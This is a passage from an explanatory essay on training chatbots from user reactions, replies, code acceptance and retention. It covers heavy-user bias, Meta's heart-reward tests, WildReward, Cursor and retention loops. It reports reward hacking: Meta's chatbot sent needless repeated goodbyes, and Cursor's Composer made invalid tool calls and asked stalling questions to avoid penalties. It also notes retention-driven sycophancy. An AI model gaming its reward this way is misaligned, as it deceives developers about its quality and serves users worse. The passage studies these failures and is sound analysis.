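The result also depends on which alternatives people see. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 percent reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. In a chatbot, the alternatives are whatever the company's current model writes, including many rewordings of the same answer.

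Comparisons also leave out how much people care about the difference between two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of users are high-income and lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out. If high-income students also use the chatbot more, an even larger share of comparisons will favor leaving it out.

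Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average usefulness. Day-to-day changes in users' moods might meet this condition, but a group's consistent preference for warm answers does not.

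### What silence does to the score

The reversal example used only thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and assumed that people were equally likely to rate answers they liked and answers they disliked. When developers also label every unrated response 0, as Han and colleagues did, the reward model learns the chance of a thumbs-up, which is the chance that a user approves of the response times the chance that an approving user clicks. Suppose two answers differ in both chances.

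| Invented example | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 80% | 60% |
| Approving users who click | 1% | 3% |
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Answer B scores more than twice as high although fewer people like it, perhaps because it ends by asking whether it was helpful. If everyone approved of answer A, its score would rise only from 0.8 to 1 percent. Getting twice as many of its satisfied users to click would raise the score to 1.6 percent. When clicks are this rare, prompting people to click can raise the score much more than improving the answers can. Han and colleagues found hearts on only about one message in a thousand. Raising the score by prompting clicks is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

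Clicks depend on more than approval. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. The resulting reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. A chatbot that asks when the lease ends before it drafts a letter to a landlord may be more useful than one that guesses, but the user gives a thumbs-up only to the draft. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Some of those users were probably rating the whole conversation, but the heart was recorded as a rating of the farewell.

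Feedback also depends on the kind of task. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of copying, which is common when people look up facts and rare in open-ended chat, however satisfied they are. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict feedback fairly well from the kind of task rather than the quality of the answer.

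Ignoring unrated responses does not solve the problem if dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones. Suppose 80 percent of users like answer A and 20 percent dislike it. If 1 percent of those who like it give it a thumbs-up and 4 percent of those who dislike it give it a thumbs-down, each group's ratings come from 0.8 percent of all users, and the answer appears to have 50 percent approval.

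The preferences of users who never click also have no effect on which answer scores higher, because these users add a 0 to every answer they see, good or bad. Statistical corrections are meant to separate approval from readiness to click, but this is hard because the company observes only the product of the two.

### Whether heavy users should count for more

The reversal looks like a mistake only if each person should count equally, and there is a reasonable case that they shouldn't. Heavy users receive most of the answers (82 percent in the invented chatbot). If the chatbot always answered warmly, users would approve of about 73 percent of its responses, compared with 54 percent if it always answered plainly. A company that wants users to like as many responses as possible should therefore choose warm answers. Someone who works with an assistant all day also has more to lose if it gets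 worse.

This argument supports weighting people by how much they use the product, but pooled ratings also weight them by how often they rate responses. Rating more often does not give someone a greater stake in the product, yet it increased heavy users' influence. They received 82 percent of the responses but gave 90 percent of the ratings, because they were twice as likely to rate a response.

The number of responses is also a poor measure of how much each one matters. A low-income student might ask only once about paying for college, and the answer could matter more to them than a year of role-play does to someone else.

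Heavy users may also have better judgment. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that many click carelessly. They propose showing users pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users do, so a company can estimate how attentive each user is and train only on the attentive users' choices. The estimates improve as a user makes more choices, so a company can identify attentive heavy users more easily than attentive light users.

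In their analysis, however, Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for every user. Suppose attentive users would pick the stronger model 70 percent of the time. A user who picks it only half the time seems to be choosing at random, but may prefer the weaker model's plainer style. If light users have different tastes, this filter could remove them for disagreeing. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first when the assumption fails.

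Experience is a good reason to give a user's feedback extra weight when judging a response takes knowledge. A programmer who has used an assistant for months may notice errors that a beginner would miss. But it is much less clear why that programmer should decide how warmly the assistant talks to the beginner.

The main argument for equal weight is that one default serves everyone. Shirali and colleagues consider how to train a single model for people with different preferences when it cannot tell them apart. They treat the average across users as the natural goal, and say that weighing people unequally "requires strong justifications". Some measures in other fields already give users equal weight. *Expanding Click and Buy rates* (2019), a review of measures for recommendation systems, describes one that averages individual users' click rates so that a few very active people do not dominate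 the result.

To give a chatbot's users equal weight, the company would average each person's ratings before combining them, and the plain answer would win. But the result would be noisy, because the 90 light users supply only about two ratings a week between them, and each of those ratings would have to count eighty times as much as a heavy user's. A few careless clicks could change the result, so the company would have to wait months for a reliable score or ask light users for their opinions directly.

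Giving every user's feedback equal weight seems the better starting point for a default tone, because the default affects everyone and heavy users' experience doesn't make them much better judges of it. The case for giving experienced users more weight is stronger for specialized work such as programming, and the conversation usually shows what kind of work the user is doing.

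## Training on reactions and replies

Meta has tested letting users' approval help set a chatbot's default tone. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI to earn heart reactions and compared the resulting models on live users.

The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link to retention, which is whether a user is still active after a set period, here during the second week. Among new users, after adjusting for first-day activity, those who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the responses had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 percent lower odds. But only about 0.1 percent of responses get a heart, so ten percentage points is an enormous difference, and the link is weak for a typical user. People who enjoy chatbots may also give more hearts and stay longer whatever the answers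 are like.

Only about 0.1 percent of responses naturally receive a heart, but Han and colleagues raised the proportion to 10 percent in their million training examples. The reward model therefore overestimates the probability of a heart, but it can still rank responses. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85 percent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier models also had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of A/B tests. None of those models had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation did not guarantee that the scores would stay accurate once a model was trained to raise them.

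Meta combined the heart reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgments. Each reward scored responses to its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0 in a baseline model, 0.1 in a "moderate" one and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three models.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
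|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Responses that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate model and 28 percent with the aggressive one. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The gap between two scores is more informative. The aggressive model scored 0.25 below the baseline, which by the loss formula for comparisons means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate model's about 52 percent of the time. The average losses are modest, but they could be larger for some kinds of question.

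Han and colleagues think some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable, because training for hearts takes effort away from training for helpfulness. Otherwise, the rewards for hearts and helpfulness tended to agree. Hearts and safety tended to conflict. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave some justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. A later Meta team judged signals like hearts unsuitable for direct optimization.

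### A cheerful tone and needless goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. Responses had more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, but their length hardly changed. When one user said thanks, the baseline model wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a model trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity."

Both models trained on hearts also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline finished by asking what was on their mind, while the version that scored higher for hearts offered encouragement and a list of resources. When another user greeted the chatbot, it replied with a goodbye.

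Users tended to give hearts to farewells, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. The aggressive model repeated its goodbyes turn after turn, which Han and colleagues classed as reward hacking. The moderate model said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, but they did not see it repeat goodbyes in this way.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. Even if every added goodbye had been twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, as goodbyes were in the training data, they would explain only about 7 percent of the aggressive model's gain. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

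### What the hearts show about heavy users

Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. In the A/B tests, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Feedback from a few kinds of use therefore changed the tone of a general-purpose assistant that people also used for factual questions.

Han and colleagues report results by use rather than by person, so it is unclear whether heavy users were responsible. The 100,000 hearts in the training data could have come from nearly 100,000 people or from a few thousand who click habitually.

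The retention result suggests one way heavy users could come to dominate the feedback. If people who give more hearts are more likely to stay, they will see more responses and have more chances to give hearts. The effect was small, however, and Han and colleagues did not measure how much the users who stayed used the chatbot afterward.

Not knowing who gave the hearts also makes the A/B test results less certain. The significance calculation treats a million prompts in each group as independent events, which puts the moderate model's gain at about 97 extra hearts. But Meta assigned users, not prompts, to groups, and one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts, so a few more such users in one group could produce a difference by chance. If this clustering increased the variance of the result by 17 percent, the moderate model's gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level.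 The aggressive model's gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large.

### Reading satisfaction from replies

Few users leave hearts, but anyone who continues a conversation writes a reply, which may contain praise or a complaint. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. They adapted the list from earlier work that used GPT-4 to analyze conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

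About 12.8 percent of multi-turn WildChat conversations contained such a signal, and dissatisfaction appeared in two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction. Shi and colleagues warn that their data may therefore underrepresent satisfied users.

How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Shi and colleagues found signals in at most 6 percent of messages. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as 17 percent negative, 1 percent positive and the rest neutral. Liu and colleagues labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, but they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information, while Peng and colleagues required strong evidence of the user's attitude. Under any of these definitions, someone who asks one question and leaves supplies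 no feedback.

A complaint shows that a response was bad but does not supply a better one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize what the user seemed to want and write a new response based on that summary. They then trained models to prefer the new response to the one the user had complained about. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3 to 34.9 percent. But Phi 3 reached 32.5 percent when it was trained without user feedback, on responses that GPT-4 wrote and judged for a different set of prompts. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from GPT-4. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better without user feedback.

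### WildReward

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on the replies themselves. A language model sorted each reply into one of five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral replies and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, which left 186,000 examples. For a response with label *y*, their reward model, WildReward, estimates the chance that *y* is above each level and adds up the results:

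$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

They then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training pushed it toward the response with the highest reward and away from the one with the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an existing reward model scored the responses. The average rose only to 58.6 when the model wrote all the responses before training started.

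WildReward also did better than much larger reward models on a test of choosing correct answers over wrong ones written in an appealing style. The heart reward model was poor at judging facts. The difference may arise because users often complain about errors but tend to give hearts for warmth.

Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of the same size, one from ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on data from more users did consistently better. This might be because more users bring more varied preferences, or because heavy users repeat themselves. A company that lets a few heavy users fill its dataset may end up with a worse reward model, apart from any unfairness. The benchmark measured general quality and did not test whether light users got the answers they wanted.

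The labels needed checking because some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these cases, about 0.3 percent of the data. The corrections raised the rate at which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 29 to 90 percent. On harmless requests, however, they lowered the rate at which the reward model preferred the helpful answer to a refusal from 97 to 72 percent.

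WildReward's results may come only partly from user feedback. When a user's reply was unclear, the labeling instructions allowed the language model to label the chatbot's response positive or negative based on its quality. Some of the "user feedback" is therefore the language model's assessment, and Peng and colleagues do not report how much.

### Why replies make noisy training data

Liu and colleagues found that replies revealed a lot about users, some of whom were poor guides for training. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the Chatbot Arena chats, many people who praised the model were trying to jailbreak it (get it to break its safety rules) and used praise as encouragement. Users also sometimes thank a chatbot for work that has failed.

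They therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the ones in most of the logs, wrote new versions of responses that had drawn complaints. It was given the complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. The scores with requests from WildChat were as follows.

| Training data | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, complex tasks | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, complex tasks |
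|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New responses based on the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New responses that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint made the models better at short questions but worse at complex tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex tasks already had clear instructions, and that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes made the models follow those instructions less closely. They also tried the simpler method of encouraging responses that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. This left Vicuna about the same on short questions and slightly worse on complex tasks.

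Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that evaluations of this kind underestimate feedback. They had two models revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it. The smaller model fixed it 53 percent of the time with the complaint and 26 percent without. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge rated that revision better just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. The judge seemed to favor improvements in style.

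Liu and colleagues relied on AI judges too, so they may have missed some real improvements. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual responses and did not train any models. Their automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was higher (0.81) on errors they had planted, and complaints helped there too.

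They also judged that only 48 percent of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which may explain why a useful reply can still be bad training data. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, their reply shows clearly what they want. But a company that trained on it would be teaching the chatbot to give vegan recipes to everyone.

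The same difficulty arises when a company does without labels altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model interpret each reply for itself. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in its original response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

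Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the token being scored, and *y<sub><i</sub>* is the part of the response before it. Training makes a token more likely if *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, when a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" get large negative values. The model learns to write more formal work emails, including for people who liked the casual ones. Unrelated replies produce values near zero, so they do little harm.

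With 14,000 conversations that researchers had selected for feedback, the method raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. With randomly chosen conversations, it raised the rate to 50.7 percent, but performance on hard math and coding questions fell slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish sincere feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

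### Accepted and rejected code

Coding tools can collect feedback that is closer to the result. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model behind Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. If they don't, Cursor can treat the suggestion as rejected, which is a safer inference than treating a missing heart as disapproval.

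The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

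The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. The improvement came almost entirely from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Pressing Tab is still a quick decision, and the programmer may delete the code a minute later. For Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test, training on live use increased the measure of edits that stay in the project by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

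Composer still found ways to exploit this reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask fewer questions, but in both cases the change came from how the reward worked rather than how much the user needed to clarify. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits.

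Heavy users have a large signal share here too, because nearly every suggestion produces a signal. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, by Cursor's figures, the median developer generates about 700 lines of code a week with its tools, and one at the 90th percentile about 9,000. The top tenth must therefore generate at least two and a half times as much code as the bottom half, though lines of code are only a rough guide to the number of suggestions a person sees. Programmers probably agree more about whether code works than chatbot users do about tone, but they may still disagree about how often a suggestion is worth the interruption.

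## Selecting models for engagement and return visits

A company can release whichever version of a chatbot people use more, without interpreting individual reactions. Meta judged its social chatbots this way, and Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions that they built between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch, and the other eight went to people who chat with AI characters on Meta's apps.

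The team wanted to increase engagement. Nobody can calculate in advance how a change to a model will affect engagement, so the team made small changes and measured the result of each.

### Meta's development cycle

Each cycle after the launch began with conversations from users of the current version. Software removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, then thinned out prompts that closely resembled one another. This probably removed some heavy users' conversations, since a person who keeps asking for the same story sends many similar prompts.

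The team then adjusted the sample so that at least 10 percent of it came from the first turn of a conversation and no character accounted for more than 3 percent. Another rule balanced short and long conversations, with the stated aims of serving both newcomers' first impressions and "power user retention." The published rules cap each character's share but not each user's, so someone who talks to fifty characters could supply a lot of data without any character reaching its limit.

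Annotators compared responses for how engaging they were, and the team used the results to update its reward models and then the chat model. The team checked the new version offline, then ran an A/B test with live users. Conversations with the new version supplied the data for the next cycle.

Recent conversations were especially useful for training. One A/B test compared two models that differed only in their reinforcement learning prompts. Prompts from users of the latest version led to 10.6 percent more depth of engagement and 1.6 percent more breadth than prompts from users of earlier versions. The method therefore works best when it fits each model closely to the product's current users.

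The choice of practice prompts can also favor certain uses. Developers often have a model practice on the prompts where its responses get the lowest average scores. But Meta's reward model tended to score long conversations lower, so this approach over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The team instead chose prompts whose responses varied most in score.

### Breadth and depth

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a person was active. Depth is the average total use among people who were active at all. For a test group of *n* people over *D* periods,

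$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d} \qquad\qquad \text{Depth} = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

where *Y<sub>i,d</sub>* is 1 if person *i* was active in period *d*, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the person's total use during the test, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if they used the product at all.

The eight public releases had the following results in week-long A/B tests.

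| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues summarize this as gains in seven of eight releases, which is true of each measure separately. Only six releases improved both measures, and both gains were statistically significant in only four of those (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 percent in a test against a text-only version.

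Measures of breadth, such as the number of days a person is active, limit the influence of heavy users because someone who already opens the app every day cannot raise them further. Measures of depth, such as the number of messages sent, have no such limit. In a hypothetical week, 95 people send 10 messages each and five people send 400 each. With a new model, the 95 send 8 each and the five send 500 each, so the total rises from 2,950 to 3,260 even though most people send fewer messages.

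| Invented example | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from each of 95 light users | 10 | 8 |
| Messages from each of 5 heavy users | 400 | 500 |
| Total messages | 2,950 | 3,260 |
| Depth (average per active user) | 29.5 | 32.6 |
| Median user's messages | 10 | 8 |

Depth rises by 10.5 percent, even though 95 percent of people use the product less. Breadth might not change, because the light users could open the app on the same days but leave sooner. The median would show this decline, but Nie and colleagues report only averages. In versions 11 and 13, depth rose far more than breadth, so most of the extra use came from people doing more in the periods when they were active. The averages can't show whether everyone chatted a little more or a few people chatted much more.

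Depth can even rise when nobody uses the product more. If 45 of the 95 light users leave and everyone else sends as many messages as before, the average rises 54 percent, from 29.5 to 45.5 messages, while total messages fall by 15 percent. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) similarly warns that clicks per active user can rise while total use declines. Breadth would fall in this case, as long as the company still counted the people who left, which is a good reason to report both measures, as Meta did.

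### What went wrong with version 12

Before each release, Meta used its reward models to compare the new version's responses with the old version's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 percent on user traffic, the highest of any release, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testing. After its release, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent.

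Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent as a warning. The evidence for this limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5 and 68.1 percent on user traffic and were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but in their own results version 14 exceeded it.

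The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, against 3 for version 11 and 11 for version 14. The team also watches for such gaps, but it cannot tell from a single failure how large a gap is dangerous.

Version 12 was one reason the team decided not to use thumbs-ups and similar signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. The other reasons were four biases in the signals, three of which came up earlier: users seldom reward clarifying questions, they tend to give feedback at the end of a conversation, and the balance of positive and negative signals differs between uses. The fourth was that reward models relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. If a user was delighted two messages ago, the reward model may predict a thumbs-up for a poor reply.

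The decision removed only one of the ways users' behavior shaped the model. Thumbs-ups and continued chats still helped determine which responses the model imitated. Heavy users presumably still supplied many of the sampled conversations, and their use still counted toward depth, one of Meta's two main measures of success.

### Why short tests include too many heavy users

Even a measure that counted everyone in a test equally would give heavy users too much weight, because they are more likely to be in the test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* with a website that has 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50 percent chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the sample.

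Now suppose a new version raises each heavy user's satisfaction by ten points and lowers each light user's by ten. The average change across all 200 people is zero, but the one-day test would show a gain of about 3.3 points. Random assignment does not prevent this discrepancy, because it divides only the people who show up that day between the two versions.

If a person uses the product on any given day with probability *p*, the chance that they appear in a test lasting *k* days is

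$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This gives the following chances for three kinds of user.

| Length of test | Daily user | About once a week | About once a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| 7 days | 100% | 66% | 21% |
| 28 days | 100% | 99% | 61% |

A week-long test like Meta's would therefore miss about a third of weekly users and four-fifths of monthly ones. Wang and colleagues show that under fairly general conditions the resulting bias is roughly inversely proportional to the test's length, so doubling the length only halves the bias. They also propose a correction that repeats the calculation with each day left out in turn, which indicates how fast the estimate changes as the test gets longer. In a simulated 14-day test, the ordinary estimate was about 7 percent too high, and the correction removed nearly all of the error.

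However, the correction assumes that the new version does not change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable for most product tests but advise companies to check it. A version designed to increase return visits would violate the assumption if it succeeded, so a company with that goal cannot safely rely on the correction.

The timing of a test also affects who is included in it. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) points out that a weekend test includes a disproportionate number of people who have weekends off. Running the test for a full week avoids that problem, but any test misses people who are inactive while it runs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on lessons from industry, notes that the change being tested may affect these people differently. If it does, the test cannot show the change's true long-term effect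 without further assumptions.

### Return visits as the target

Companies have selected chatbot responses for engagement since at least the early 2020s. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on conversations from Chai's app, where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot, which used a small, now long-obsolete model, wrote several responses at each turn and showed the user the highest-scoring one. In their best test, this made conversations 70 percent longer. They also compared three reward models over 30 days.

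| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding responses that people wanted to replace improved retention much more, so longer conversations were not necessarily better, even in an entertainment app.

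Chai's data also show how much an average can depend on extreme use. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten or fewer messages, 1.2 percent had more than 500, and 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. The 1.2 percent accounted for at least 10.5 messages of the average length. Irvine and colleagues therefore left every conversation of more than 100 messages out of the average. This reduces the influence of heavy use, but it also means that a conversation that grows from 90 to 110 messages is excluded, which may lower the average.

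Slingshot AI selects for return visits in a more sensitive setting, with its mental health support chatbot, Ash. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of changes to Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions for its conversations. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions. After a clinical review, the company tested up to three candidates for about 48 hours and compared how many users came back the next day. It rejected any candidate that did worse on safety or sycophancy checks, then adopted the best remaining one if it beat the current instructions.

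The measured gains add up to a 29.4 percent increase in next-day retention. But picking the best result each time favors lucky results, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 13.2 percent. Only two of the eight rounds were statistically convincing on their own. Tests this short also miss most people who open the app once a week.

Slingshot chose return visits over changes in symptoms because the app records visits automatically, while questionnaires are a burden and many people drop out before completing them. It also cites a finding that Ash users who engaged more improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. This makes retention a plausible stand-in for benefit, but improvement may partly explain engagement, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the app and people it doesn't help may leave.

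Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, went on to train a model for Ash. They first built a separate model that predicts 39 user behaviors, including gaining an insight, agreeing, complaining and returning within a few days. They then tested different combinations of these predictions as rewards in simulated conversations. Directly rewarding predicted return visits worked poorly because the predictions hardly differed between possible replies. A combination of 26 behaviors raised predicted retention more than twice as much.

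Rewarding only users' agreement achieved 95 percent of the combination's gain. When the reward favored agreement and similar reactions, simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower distress to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. If real users respond similarly, a company that selects models for return visits could make its chatbot sycophantic without collecting any thumbs-up ratings.

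The simulations are reasonable evidence for this. When both simulated and real tests showed a significant change in retention, the changes were in the same direction 86 percent of the time. In a live A/B test, a model trained on the combination of behaviors increased retention.

### The retention loop

Retention tests give a company a reason to satisfy people who might leave. But losing dissatisfied users can make the ratings look better, as in the earlier example, and make the next model worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of speech recognition. If a product often misunderstands non-native speakers, they may stop using it. It then receives recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse for everyone else.

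Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this into a formal model. In each round, a company trains a model to minimize the average loss across its current users, and some of those users then leave. The number of users from group *k* in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(R_k^{(t)}\bigr) + b_k$$

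Here *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the number of users from the group, *R<sub>k</sub>* is their average loss, ν is the fraction who stay given that loss, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is the number of newcomers. The higher a group's loss, the fewer of its members stay to influence the next model.

In one example, two groups want the model to produce the numbers −1 and 1, which could stand for a plain and a warm tone. A user's loss is the squared distance between what they want and what they get, and the fraction who stay is *e*<sup>−loss</sup>. When the groups are equal in size, the best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1, and 37 percent of each group stay. If equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the balance can last, but it is unstable. A small imbalance grows by about 10 percent a round at first, because the model shifts toward what the larger group wants and more of the smaller group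 leave.

This model counts each user once, but the loop starts sooner when some users give more feedback than others. Suppose each group begins with 100 people and gains 100 newcomers every round, but people who like a warm tone rate twice as often as the others. The company sets the tone at the average of the ratings.

| Round | Users who want warm | Users who want plain | Tone | Warm group who stay | Plain group who stay | All users who stay |
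|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 64% | 17% | 41% |
| 1 | 164 | 117 | 0.47 | 76% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 225 | 113 | 0.60 | 85% | 8% | 59% |
| 3 | 291 | 109 | 0.68 | 91% | 6% | 67% |

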